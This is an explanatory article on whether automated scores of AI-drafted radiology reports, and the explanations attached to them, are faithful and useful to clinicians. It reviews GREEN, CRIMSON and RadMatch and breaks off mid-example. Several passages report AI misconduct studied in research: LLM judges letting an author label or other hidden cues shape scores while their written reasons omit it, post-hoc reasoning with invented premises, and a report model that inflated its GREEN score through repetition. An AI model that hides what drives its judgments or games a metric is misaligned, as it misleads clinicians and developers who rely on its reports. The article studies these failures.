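# Explanations attached to automated scores of medical reports: whether they help clinicians and whether they match the score

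## What an explained score is and how it can go wrong

A radiology report is the text in which a radiologist records what an X-ray, CT or MRI examination shows. Vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, can now draft these reports, and other software scores the drafts, usually with a number between 0 and 1 or a count of errors. Much of the newer scoring software also produces an explanation of the score, as a few sentences or a list of errors. The explanation may describe how the software arrived at the score, as readers will naturally assume, or it may be well written but have little connection to the score, and the wording alone does not show which.

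### Who grades reports, and against what

Developers grade reports to compare models. ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, listed 29 models for the findings section alone in September 2026 (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Practice Matters*). A single test set can hold thousands of examinations, so no team of radiologists could reread all the models' output each time a developer changes a model. Developers also use scores to train models, and Li, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *ReEvalMed* that a score that misses what clinicians value may then reward unsafe reports.

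Hospitals have another reason, since errors in signed reports reach patients. In a sample of 1,000 finalized hospital reports, *RadCLARE*, an error-detection program, found 437 of the 506 errors in the reference standard.

When AI drafts a report, a clinician has to decide how far to rely on it. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds review but is not an approval, to Aidoc's First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared report-writing models with a fixed template that describes a normal examination whatever the image shows. They counted clinically significant errors, meaning those that could change the patient's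 treatment or follow-up. On a large set of hospital chest X-rays, the best model averaged 2.08 such errors per report and the template averaged 2.53. Most CT models did worse than the template.

Most grading software compares the report being assessed (the candidate), usually an AI draft, with one a radiologist wrote for the same examination (the reference). Developers can make this comparison because they have archives of finished reports, but a clinician with a fresh draft has no reference. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that the missing reference is the document the software is drafting. Their own metric needs no reference because it compares the draft with findings that a vision-language model estimates from the radiograph, but its score then depends on how well that model interprets the image. They also note that if the candidate and reference both omit a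 finding, comparing them can't reveal the omission.

### An example pair

Consider an invented pair of reports on one chest X-ray, taken in a patient with a breathing tube.

| | Reference report | Candidate report |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | mildly enlarged | mildly enlarged |
| Right lower lung | patchy opacity | patchy opacity |
| Breathing tube | in good position | in good position |
| Left lung | small pneumothorax | no mention |
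| Right lung | no mention of fluid | small pleural effusion |

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. A pleural effusion is fluid in the same space. The candidate matches three findings, omits the pneumothorax and adds an effusion. Suppose both errors are clinically significant and the software uses the rule from *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which divides the number of matched findings by that number plus the number of clinically significant errors. The score is then 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

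A score of 0.60 alone is of little use to the clinician reading the draft. A longer report with six matches and four errors gets the same score, and so does one whose two errors concern the severity of known findings. The score also doesn't indicate that someone should check the left lung first.

The score also depends on how the radiologist wrote the reference report. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite reference reports in other styles, such as one that condenses the normal findings. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that the rewriting preserved the clinical meaning in 98.8% of them. But when the researchers used one common metric to score nine models against the condensed references, the first-ranked model fell to second and the third-ranked model rose to first. A low score may therefore reflect a difference in writing style as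 well as a mistake.

An explanation is supposed to fill the gap. For the example pair it might read:

> Score: 0.60. The candidate omits the small left pneumothorax. It reports a small right pleural effusion that the reference does not mention. The other three findings match.

Now the clinician knows where to look. Whether these sentences also describe what produced the 0.60 is a separate matter.

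### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

A *faithful* explanation states what determined the score. A *plausible* explanation convinces the reader. A *correct* explanation makes true statements about the report or the patient. The distinction between faithful and plausible comes from general research on language software, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also separates plausibility from correctness, since an explanation can convince people whether or not the software's output was right. The example pair shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without another.

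The first case is an explanation that is correct and plausible but unfaithful. An LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade another text, receives the candidate with a label naming an AI system as its author. It returns 0.60 and the explanation above. If someone deletes only the label, the score rises to 0.75. The label was a cue, a piece of information that should not affect the score but did. Every sentence about the pneumothorax and the effusion is still true, and a radiologist would find them plausible, but they omit the label's effect on the score. This matters well beyond radiology. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used LLM judges on clinical and health-care tasks.

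An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. Suppose the software calculates 0.60 from its two counted errors, and the explanation reads "the candidate reports an effusion that the patient does not have." A CT scan then shows the effusion, which the radiologist who wrote the reference had overlooked. The explanation is faithful because the counted error did lower the score, but it is wrong about the patient. The more cautious wording in the example, "that the reference does not mention," would still have been true. Any comparison with a reference carries this risk. Corbière and colleagues caution that an unsupported claim in a candidate may be a true finding that the radiologist left out.

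Faithful and correct explanations may still fail to convince. "Each error counts as one, however urgent" accurately describes the rule behind the 0.60, but a radiologist who considers a missed pneumothorax far worse than a small doubtful effusion will find it a poor reason for a grade. The explanation is still useful because it shows the radiologist a rule they would reject. An explanation can also be plausible but incorrect, such as a fluent sentence saying that the candidate places the opacity in the wrong lung when it does not. Readers who don't check the two reports will probably believe it.

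Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the software's own. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because someone who already knew how the software reached its output would not need the explanation. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with a language model's explanations of errors in 300 reports. Such ratings are good evidence of whether radiologists accept the reasoning, but they provide no evidence of whether that reasoning led the model to flag the error.

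### Four ways an explanation could help

People who call an explanation helpful may mean different things. Clinicians may trust the software more, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. They may follow its advice in a larger share of cases. They may make better decisions, so that more patients get the right reading or treatment. Or they may check reports faster, because the explanation shows them which sentence is doubtful.

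Clinicians can trust and use the software more while making worse decisions. As an invented example, suppose the software advises a clinician whether to accept or send back each of 100 drafts. Its advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20.

| | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
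| Advice followed, out of 100 | 70 | 82 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 74 |

With the score alone, the clinician makes 64 right decisions by following correct advice and 14 by overriding wrong advice. With explanations added, the clinician follows the advice in four more cases where it is correct and eight more where it is wrong. Trust rises and use rises by 12 cases, but four more drafts end in the wrong decision. Following wrong advice is overreliance. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. A study that reports only trust or only use cannot show whether clinicians achieved this.

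An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined software that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the software reached its output.

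The time clinicians spend checking explanations should also be measured separately, since more information can mean more work. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every flag and decide which are false. He was talking about flags on images, but a list of alleged errors in a report creates the same work. Corbière and colleagues' software keeps a record of every finding it compares, but they leave it to a future reader study to measure whether the record speeds up auditing. There is little direct evidence on explanations of report scores, because most experiments with clinicians have tested explanations of a diagnosis or a risk estimate.

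### Six kinds of error and the ReXVal dataset

To find out whether a score is any good, researchers need human judgments to compare it with. For chest X-ray reports the usual source is ReXVal, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. Its radiologists sorted errors into six categories, which much of the later grading software has taken over:

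1. a false finding, such as the effusion in the example pair;
2. an omitted finding, such as the pneumothorax;
3. a finding in the wrong location or position;
4. a finding with the wrong severity;
5. a comparison with an earlier examination that the reference does not make;
6. an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier examination.

Yu and colleagues drew 50 examinations at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with their reports. They used the radiologist's report for each examination as the reference and compared it with four candidate reports, for a total of 200 pairs. Six board-certified radiologists saw the reference at the top of a page and the four candidates below it in random order, without knowing where the candidates came from. For each candidate, they counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors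 separately in every category.

The candidates in ReXVal are real radiology reports on other patients, not AI-generated text. Yu and colleagues chose each one because it scored as most similar to the reference under one of four automatic metrics. This kept the candidates close enough to the reference for the radiologists reviewing them to identify distinct errors. But because the candidates are fairly good reports written by radiologists, results on ReXVal may not carry over to the mistakes that current models make.

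The six categories are coarse. *ReEvalMed* (Li and colleagues) notes that they have no proper place for a wrong measurement, a misplaced expression of doubt or a report that contradicts itself. A candidate report that gives a 3 cm mass as 8 cm could change treatment, whereas one that puts a tube 0.9 cm from a landmark instead of 1 cm would not. The radiologists in ReXVal counted errors but did not write down why they considered an error significant, so the dataset can be used to test a score but has no human explanations to compare with the software's.

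Experts also disagree about which errors are significant. Ostmeier and colleagues found that two ReXVal radiologists counting significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 errors on average. Corbière and colleagues built a similar dataset for CT by inserting errors into reports, all of them meant to be significant. Radiologists who read those reports logged the errors they found and rated only 29% of them as significant.

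Researchers usually express the agreement between a score and the radiologists as Kendall's tau, a measure from -1 to 1 of how closely two rankings agree. Take four candidates, A to D, in which a radiologist counts 0, 1, 3 and 4 errors, and suppose the software scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Four candidates form six pairs. In five of them the report with fewer errors has the higher score. The exception is B and C, which the software puts the wrong way round. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

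$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Error counts often tie, so most studies report a variant, tau-b, which divides by the geometric mean of the number of untied pairs in each ranking instead of by 6. If the software had given B and C the same score, five pairs would agree and none would disagree, and tau-b would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

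On ReXVal's total error counts, Corbière and colleagues report a tau of 0.79 for their software, close to the 0.81 they cite for agreement among the radiologists. On their CT reports, tau among the radiologists was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones, so a tau near the human level means less where the radiologists disagree. Pooling candidates for different radiographs also inflates tau. When Schwartz and colleagues ranked all 200 ReXVal candidates together, report length alone had a tau of 0.55 with the number of errors, since longer reports leave more room for mistakes. They therefore compare only candidates for the same radiograph.

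Even a tau of 1 would not test the explanations, because tau is calculated only from the order of the scores. Two LLM judges could both give the example pair 0.60, one because of the missed pneumothorax and the other because of the author label, and the score would count the same toward tau.

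## Scores calculated from a written list of errors

One way to make a score match its explanation is to calculate the score from the explanation. A language model lists the errors in the candidate report, and a fixed formula turns the list into a number. The model does not assign the score, so a reader should be able to trace every lost point to a listed error.

### From error sentences to a number

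GREEN, the widely used software that Ostmeier and colleagues built for chest X-rays, works this way. Its prompt contains the two reports, the six error categories from ReXVal and a template for the answer. Following the template, the model writes a short free-text explanation and then goes through the six categories. For each one it writes the number of clinically significant errors, followed by a sentence or phrase about each error. It does the same for insignificant errors and ends with the number of matched findings and their names. For the example pair, the parts that matter would look roughly like this:

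| Part of the answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Significant errors: false finding | 1. Small right pleural effusion |
| Significant errors: omitted finding | 1. The candidate omits the small left pneumothorax |
| Significant errors: other four categories | 0 |
| Matched findings | 3. Mildly enlarged heart; patchy opacity in the right lower lung; breathing tube in good position |

A short program then finds the numbers by pattern matching and puts them into the formula

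$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + \sum_{i=1}^{6} e_i}$$

where *m* is the number of matched findings and *e<sub>i</sub>* the number of clinically significant errors in category *i*. Here that gives 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60. Insignificant errors have no effect, and a candidate with no matched findings gets 0.

Ostmeier's team had GPT-4 answer this prompt for 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They made the candidate reports by deleting and shuffling sentences, changing single words, or pairing reports at random. They then trained smaller open models to write the same kind of answer, so that a hospital could run them without sending reports to an outside company.

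One of GPT-4's training answers shows that a list of errors can match its score and still omit a difference between the reports. The reference describes faint infiltrates in the "upper middle right field", and the candidate describes subpleural infiltrates in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 listed the changed location as one significant error and counted three matched findings, which gives a score of 3/4 = 0.75. But the list leaves out the change from "faint" to "subpleural", and one of the three matches is the stock phrase "No other notable findings". The arithmetic is correct, so a reader would have to compare the two reports to notice the omission.

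### Where the sentences and the number can part

The program calculates the score from the counts and ignores the sentences beside them. Suppose the model writes "2" for omitted findings but names only the pneumothorax. The formula returns 3/(3 + 3) = 0.50, although the listed errors would give 0.60. Ostmeier and colleagues describe no step that compares each count with the number of errors listed after it. The template makes such mismatches easier because the model writes each count before it lists the errors. The calculation also ignores the free-text explanation at the top of the answer, which could therefore discuss an error that the counts leave out.

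The prompt also contradicts itself, because it limits the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports, yet two of its six categories are for findings that appear in just one. Ostmeier's team acknowledge some randomness in the model's error counts and attribute it partly to the task, since radiologists also disagree about the counts.

A few lines of code could catch a count that doesn't match its list, but outside influences on the list are harder to detect. In the earlier case, deleting a label that named an AI author raised the score from 0.60 to 0.75. Under GREEN's formula, three matches and one significant error give 0.75. The label could therefore have lowered the score only by changing the list, for instance if the model classified the effusion as significant when the label was there and insignificant when it wasn't. The explanation would then describe the arithmetic exactly but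 omit the label. Calculating the score makes the explanation faithful about the last step, from list to number, but doesn't show why the model put an error on the list. Researchers have to test that by changing the input, for example by correcting a named error and rescoring.

For developers who score thousands of reports, GREEN also produces a summary, which can match the score less closely than the explanations of single reports do. The software groups similar error sentences within each category, takes the largest group and prints the sentences closest to its center. A common mistake, such as inventing a small right effusion, will appear in the summary, but a pneumothorax missed in three reports out of a thousand probably won't, although it lowers the average score like any other significant error. The sample summary that the team published also has odd entries. The one for wrong severity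 reads only "Bilateral pleural effusion", which doesn't show what was wrong with the severity. The one for a false comparison concerns a discussion between doctors rather than a comparison with an earlier examination.

### What the validation tested

Ostmeier and colleagues tested GREEN against radiologists' error counts, against radiologists' preferences and against GPT-4's text.

On ReXVal, the GREEN score had a Kendall's tau of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error counts. The plain sum of the errors GREEN listed had a tau of 0.79, close to the agreement between radiologists. Part of the gap arises because the radiologists' totals included insignificant errors, which the GREEN formula leaves out. GREEN's counts were much less reliable within categories. Their accuracy against the average radiologist was 0.34 for false findings and 0.38 for omitted ones, so the total can be about right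 even when the listed errors are wrong.

For the preference test, two radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays and chose the better of two AI-written reports for each. The researchers dropped the cases where the two disagreed. In the rest, GREEN gave the higher score to the preferred report 62% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 75%, which just includes the 50% expected by chance. Choosing the report with fewer listed errors did slightly worse, at 57%, but the intervals overlap too much to tell which method is better.

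Of these tests, only the comparison with GPT-4 measured wording. On 10,000 pairs kept out of training, the model chosen for GREEN reached 0.83 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. This is evidence that the small model learned to imitate GPT-4. If both models listed the same nonexistent error, the similarity would go up.

Nobody in these tests judged whether a sentence describing an error was true, or used one to correct a report or improve a model. Ostmeier's team reasonably present the explanations as a way for developers and clinicians to find weaknesses, but did not test this use.

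Later work gives reasons to doubt the lists. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark errors in 624 candidates that, unlike those in ReXVal, were written by three AI models. Across the full set, GREEN's scores correlated more strongly with the number of significant errors than those of the other metrics tested, but tau was only 0.18 (with the sign reversed, because a higher score should mean fewer errors).

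*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) examined error counts from different combinations of LLM judges and prompts. Most combinations counted too many significant errors when radiologists had marked fewer than six, and too few when they had marked more. When the researchers removed more than one finding from a report, every combination undercounted the omissions. Undercounting is worse for clinicians than overcounting because a false alarm takes only a minute to check, whereas a reader can't spot an omitted finding in the draft itself and may take a short list of errors to mean that nothing else is missing.

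### Weighting errors by severity

GREEN's formula also gives every significant error the same weight. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes a finer list, in which an LLM judge marks the words that contain each error and labels them critical, significant or insignificant. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, put severity into the formula itself. Their software extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight:

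| Label | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | well-placed tube or line |
| Expected or benign | 0 | age-related changes in the spine |

The label can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 and may need follow-up at 25.

When the candidate has more correct weight than false weight, the score is the weight of the matched findings, minus the weight of the false ones, divided by the total weight of the reference. Suppose the software labels the pneumothorax in the example pair urgent, the opacity actionable, and the heart, the tube and the effusion not actionable. The matched findings weigh 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.0, the false effusion weighs 0.25 and the reference weighs 2.0 in total:

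$$\frac{1.0 - 0.25}{2.0} \approx 0.38$$

If the candidate had reported the pneumothorax but omitted the enlarged heart, the score would be (1.75 − 0.25)/2.0 = 0.75. GREEN would give both candidates 0.60 if it counted either omission as significant. A finding with a significant mistake in its details gets partial credit. For example, the opacity would get half its weight if the candidate put it in the wrong lung. A score of 0 means the draft is no better than a template describing a normal examination, and a negative score means it is worse.

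The weights make the score more informative, but they also make it depend on more decisions by the software. If the software labeled the small pneumothorax actionable instead of urgent, the same list of errors would give (1.0 − 0.25)/1.5 = 0.50. An explanation that names the errors without their labels can't account for the difference between 0.38 and 0.50. Baharoon and colleagues compared the software's labels with those of three radiologists. On errors that both the software and the radiologist had found, the labels agreed in 75% to 82% of cases, and most disagreements were between neighboring labels.

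CRIMSON also ranked the candidates as radiologists did in all 30 cases of a test called RadJudge, while GREEN did so in 10. The same team designed both the test and CRIMSON, and several of the test's categories, such as handling normal findings and patient context, correspond to features of the software. The result is therefore better evidence that CRIMSON works as its designers intended than that it would outperform GREEN on ordinary reports.

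### A record for every finding

Corbière and colleagues object that GREEN and CRIMSON each produce their lists in a single pass over the two reports, with no check that the list is complete. GREEN's error sentences don't point to a particular sentence in either report, and CRIMSON leaves out normal findings. On a CT scan ordered to look for a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" is a normal finding, but it is also the answer to the doctor's question. CRIMSON doesn't lower the score of a candidate report that omits it. Corbière and colleagues' software, RadMatch, divides the work into three stages and stores the result of each.

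In the first stage, extraction, a language model reads each report separately and splits it into findings, each the smallest statement that could have a clinical consequence. For each finding, the model records whether it is normal or abnormal, the side of the body, any change since an earlier examination, any measurements, and one of four levels of significance (critical, urgent, notable or routine). The level of a normal finding depends on the question it answers. For example, "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected an embolism and routine otherwise.

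In the matching stage, the model pairs findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even when the reports contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a pair, so the software counts one contradiction instead of an omission plus a false finding. One finding can match several, as when the reference mentions effusions on both sides and the candidate describes each side separately. A program then checks that every finding is either in a pair or on the list of unmatched findings, and that the model hasn't invented any. If the check fails, the model redoes the matching, up to twice. The check can't detect a pair that makes no medical sense.

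Grading comes last. Fixed rules and the language model compare each pair on ten attributes, including location, severity, diagnosis and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care and minor if the candidate is partly right. The rules handle what a program can compare directly. For example, they flag a difference in size for the model to grade only if it exceeds both 20% and 2 mm. Each pair then receives the verdict correct, partly correct or incorrect, and each unmatched finding is either missing or unsupported. With plausible levels of significance, the record for the example pair would be:

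| Reference | Candidate | Verdict | Significance | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | correct | notable | 0 |
| Patchy opacity, right lower lung | Patchy opacity, right lower lung | correct | urgent | 0 |
| Breathing tube in good position | Breathing tube in good position | correct | routine | 0 |
| Small left pneumothorax | none | missing | urgent | 1 |
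| none | Small right pleural effusion | unsupported | notable | 1 |

The main score is the number of errors above the routine level:

$$\text{sER} = \sum_{e \in E} \mathbf{1}[\sigma(e) \in \{\text{critical, urgent, notable}\}]$$

*E* is the set of errors in the record, and σ(*e*) is the significance of error *e*. The bracketed term is 1 if the error is at one of the three levels and 0 if it is routine. When two paired findings differ in significance, the error takes the higher level, so denying an urgent edema is an urgent error even though "no edema" would be routine by itself. The example pair scores 2 because it has one missing finding and one unsupported finding. The longer report, with six matches and four significant errors, scores 4, although it gets the same GREEN score as the example pair.

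RadMatch gives no credit for matches, so repeating text in a candidate report can't improve its score. Corbière's team cite earlier work in which training a report-writing model to maximize GREEN made its reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. When Corbière's team duplicated the text of every ReXVal candidate, the average GREEN score rose by 0.08, while RadMatch's error count barely changed.

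An ordinary program does the final addition, and anyone with the stored record can repeat it, so the record faithfully explains how the findings and verdicts became a 2. RadMatch also stores the model's written reasons for its matches and grades. A reason such as "these describe the same opacity because…" may not reflect what led the model to pair two findings, just as an explanation of a whole report's score may not reflect what led the model to that score.

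### What radiologists changed in the record

Because the decisions are in separate rows, radiologists can check them one at a time. GREEN was never tested this way. Corbière and colleagues used 60 examinations (48 CT scans and 12 chest X-rays), with candidate reports from 13 report-writing models and six normal templates. Three radiologists each reviewed 20 examinations, with both reports and RadMatch's decisions in view. Together they confirmed or corrected all 1,091 decisions.

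The reviewers confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted were errors. They agreed much less often with its judgments of significance. Of 100 errors that RadMatch labelled significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and decided that 4 weren't errors. They also upgraded 10 errors to significant and added 3 significant ones that were missing from the record. Agreement on significant errors was lowest for abdominal CT, where they kept 43 of 61, compared with 23 of 28 for chest CT and 9 of 11 for chest X-rays.

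A clinician can usually rely on a row that reports a difference between the two texts, but a radiologist would reject about a quarter of the rows marked significant. The score counts only those marked rows, so it depends most on the least reliable part of the list. The corrections partly cancel out, and in 53 of the 60 examinations the corrected count was within one error of the original.

These percentages probably overstate the software's accuracy. The radiologists could see its decisions during their review, and people tend to accept an answer that looks reasonable. Corbière's team say the audit measures how often experts accept the software's decisions, not how well those decisions agree with an unaided reading. Only one radiologist reviewed each examination, so the audit also can't show how often a second one would have made different corrections. Radiologists agree poorly about significance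 on CT reports, so some of the 25 rejected calls may reflect the reviewer's threshold as much as a mistake by the software.

### What the record adds to a bare count

All this machinery might be worth having if it made the score more accurate. To find out, Corbière and colleagues gave the same language model both reports and simply asked for the number of clinically significant errors. They compared the answers with radiologists' counts on ReXVal, on Xu's dataset, on their own CT reports and on RadPref, a chest X-ray dataset from Baharoon's team. The values are Kendall's tau:

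| Dataset | Errors the radiologists counted | One direct question | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | all | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Xu's dataset | significant | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RadPref | all | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CT reports | significant | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| CT reports | all | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The direct question did about as well in four rows and clearly better in the last. Splitting reports into findings, matching them and grading them produced a score that someone can check, but did not by itself bring the score closer to the radiologists' counts.

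The direct question asked for significant errors, but the model seems to have counted nearly all errors. On ReXVal, it counted 1.69 errors per report and RadMatch counted 1.17. The radiologists counted 1.64 errors per report, of which 1.17 were significant. On the CT reports, the direct count followed the radiologists' count of insignificant errors as closely as their count of significant ones, while RadMatch's count did not. On Xu's dataset, however, the direct count was closer to the radiologists' count of significant errors. They counted 3.94 per report, compared with 3.43 from the direct question and 2.18 from RadMatch.

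The list of errors also lets developers see what kind of mistake a model makes, which a low average score would not reveal. For 86% of the abdominal examinations whose reference report describes a prostate, Merlin, a model that writes CT reports, wrote that the uterus had been removed.

A clinician can check an error count against its list, but the count can change with the language model and between runs of the same model. RadMatch found an average of 1.62 errors per ReXVal report with GPT-4.1 as its language model and 1.41 with Claude Opus 5.5, although both versions ranked the reports about equally well. Repeated runs with one model gave the same count for 99.5% of the chest X-ray pairs but only 76% of the CT pairs. Each run's list explains that run's score, and a clinician who sees "2 significant errors" needs to know which model produced the list before comparing it with a count of 3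 from another hospital.

### When the reference is at fault

GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch all treat the reference report as the truth, and its style alone can change the score. Jeong and colleagues rewrote references from four chest X-ray datasets in 12 ways and found that this changed the ranking of models. Some rewrites merged separate statements about the heart and the area around it, some replaced explicit denials such as "no effusion" with "pleura appear normal", and others changed the layout or the level of detail. CRIMSON's average scores were the most stable of the metrics they highlighted. GREEN's changed about three times as much, partly because it counts normal findings, which radiologists report in very different ways. RadMatch, which the study did not include, ignores omitted routine normal findings because of this variation.

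In one case from Jeong's team, a candidate report missed a stable granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but correctly described the normal findings, and it scored 0.833 on GREEN. The researchers then condensed the normal findings in the reference into a general statement, which radiologists had judged clinically equivalent to the original. GREEN no longer matched any of the candidate's normal findings, and its formula gives 0 when there are no matches. An explanation reading "one missed granuloma, no matched findings" would fit that score exactly, but a clinician couldn't tell from it that the same candidate had scored 0.833 against the original reference. The team recommends scoring each candidate against several equivalent references and reporting how much the score varies.

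If the radiologist overlooked a finding, every version of the report will omit it, so having several versions won't help. Corbière and colleagues estimated how much such omissions could affect comparisons between models. On two CT datasets, the best-placed model would do as well as the normal template only if 43% of its unsupported significant claims on one dataset, or 69% on the other, turned out not to be errors. Roughly half those shares would be enough if the claims were true findings missing from the reference. Omissions on that scale seem unlikely, so the comparison probably holds.

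The score for a single report can match its list of errors and still be wrong. In one chest CT from the same study, RadMatch counted four significant errors. The candidate report said there were no enlarged lymph nodes, but the reference report listed one measuring 13 mm. The candidate also described an enlarged heart, a widened pulmonary artery and a catheter running from the esophagus into the stomach, none of which the reference mentions. But the patient was intubated, and intubated patients often have a feeding tube that a radiologist may not bother to report. If the catheter was there, the correct count is three, and the list and the score are both wrong even though they agree. A radiologist who opens the scan can check for the catheter and reject that error, but someone who has only the two reports cannot.

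## Scores that a language model states with its reasons

GREEN and RadMatch calculate the score from a list of errors, so a reader can at least redo the arithmetic. Many LLM judges instead read the reports and write some reasons and a number, with no rule for getting the number from the reasons. For the example pair, a judge could name the missed pneumothorax and the false effusion and then give 0.40, 0.60 or 0.75.

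A language model's score does not always match its stated reasons. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts who graded students' mathematics. In two of its published cases, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too many points.

### Which comes first

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. The stated reasons can therefore influence the score only if they come before it. For example, after writing "the candidate omits the small left pneumothorax," the model may give a lower score than it otherwise would.

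A score-first explanation may still be faithful, if the model goes on to name what lowered the score.

Many current models also write a long passage of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before their visible answer. A score at the top of the visible answer therefore follows some reasoning, and the explanation below it is a second account that may differ from that earlier reasoning.

A language model's score can change a good deal depending on whether it writes the score before or after its reasons. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had language models grade 25 sets of dialogues in both orders. One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The differences were smaller after the researchers removed some special rules from the prompt, so they depend on the prompt's wording as well as the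 order.

Writing the reasons first also makes contradictions less likely. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), scores written first did not always match the reasons that followed, whereas scores written after an analysis consistently did. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the same problem when language models reviewed code for computer chips. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. When the models had to give their reasons first, they got all 15 right. Telling them to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first tripled the output length and lowered accuracy by a point on average. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

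It is less clear that reasons-first scores are more accurate. They did better on 85% of the measures in the 2024 dialogue-quality study, but *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found no significant difference between the two orders with ChatGPT. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model judging short text continuations agreed more closely with people when it gave the score first. Because the researchers needed only the scores, this order also let them cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

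Developers have reasons to have the model generate either the score or the explanation first, and some require the score first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a judge prompt that requires the verdict before the explanation. A clinician who sees only the finished output can't tell which the model generated first, since software can rearrange the parts for display.

### Why putting the reasons first is not enough

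When a language model writes its reasons before the score, the reasons can influence the score, but a cue such as the author label may still shape both. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models used hidden cues to reach an answer but didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

The score may also be fixed before the model writes any reasons. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its internal activity. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use an external tool. In some cases their probe could predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. When they altered the internal activity to push the decision the other way, the model's behavior changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the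 test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for question answering. When the researchers pushed models toward a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes supported that answer with invented premises, and sometimes the answer didn't follow from the premises.

A successful probe is weak evidence by itself. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe may only be detecting a word the model is about to write. In one experiment, the probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, but was right 86% of the time one token before. The experiments that altered the model's internal activity are more convincing because they changed what the model did.

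Written steps can also matter a lot. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small models on school mathematics and stopped them after the first step to ask for the answer. On problems they eventually solved, the models gave the right answer at that point less than 5% of the time. A grade between 0 and 1 is probably easier to guess early than the result of a multi-step calculation, so models may decide early more often when they score reports, though none of these experiments tested that.

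*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviewed studies in which LLM judges explained their scores. It found evidence that writing reasons can bring the scores closer to human ones, but none of the studies had examined whether the explanations were faithful.

### RadReason: a reason and a count for each kind of error

In *RadReason*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open language model to grade chest X-ray reports against a reference. The model writes a block of reasoning with a sentence or two on each of the six ReXVal categories, and gives each category a sub-score equal to its number of errors. The total score is the sum of the six sub-scores.

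In one of the team's published examples, the reference describes changes after surgical removal of the upper lobe of the left lung, with no new disease. The candidate describes a small left pleural effusion and no new disease. The output, in shortened form, was:

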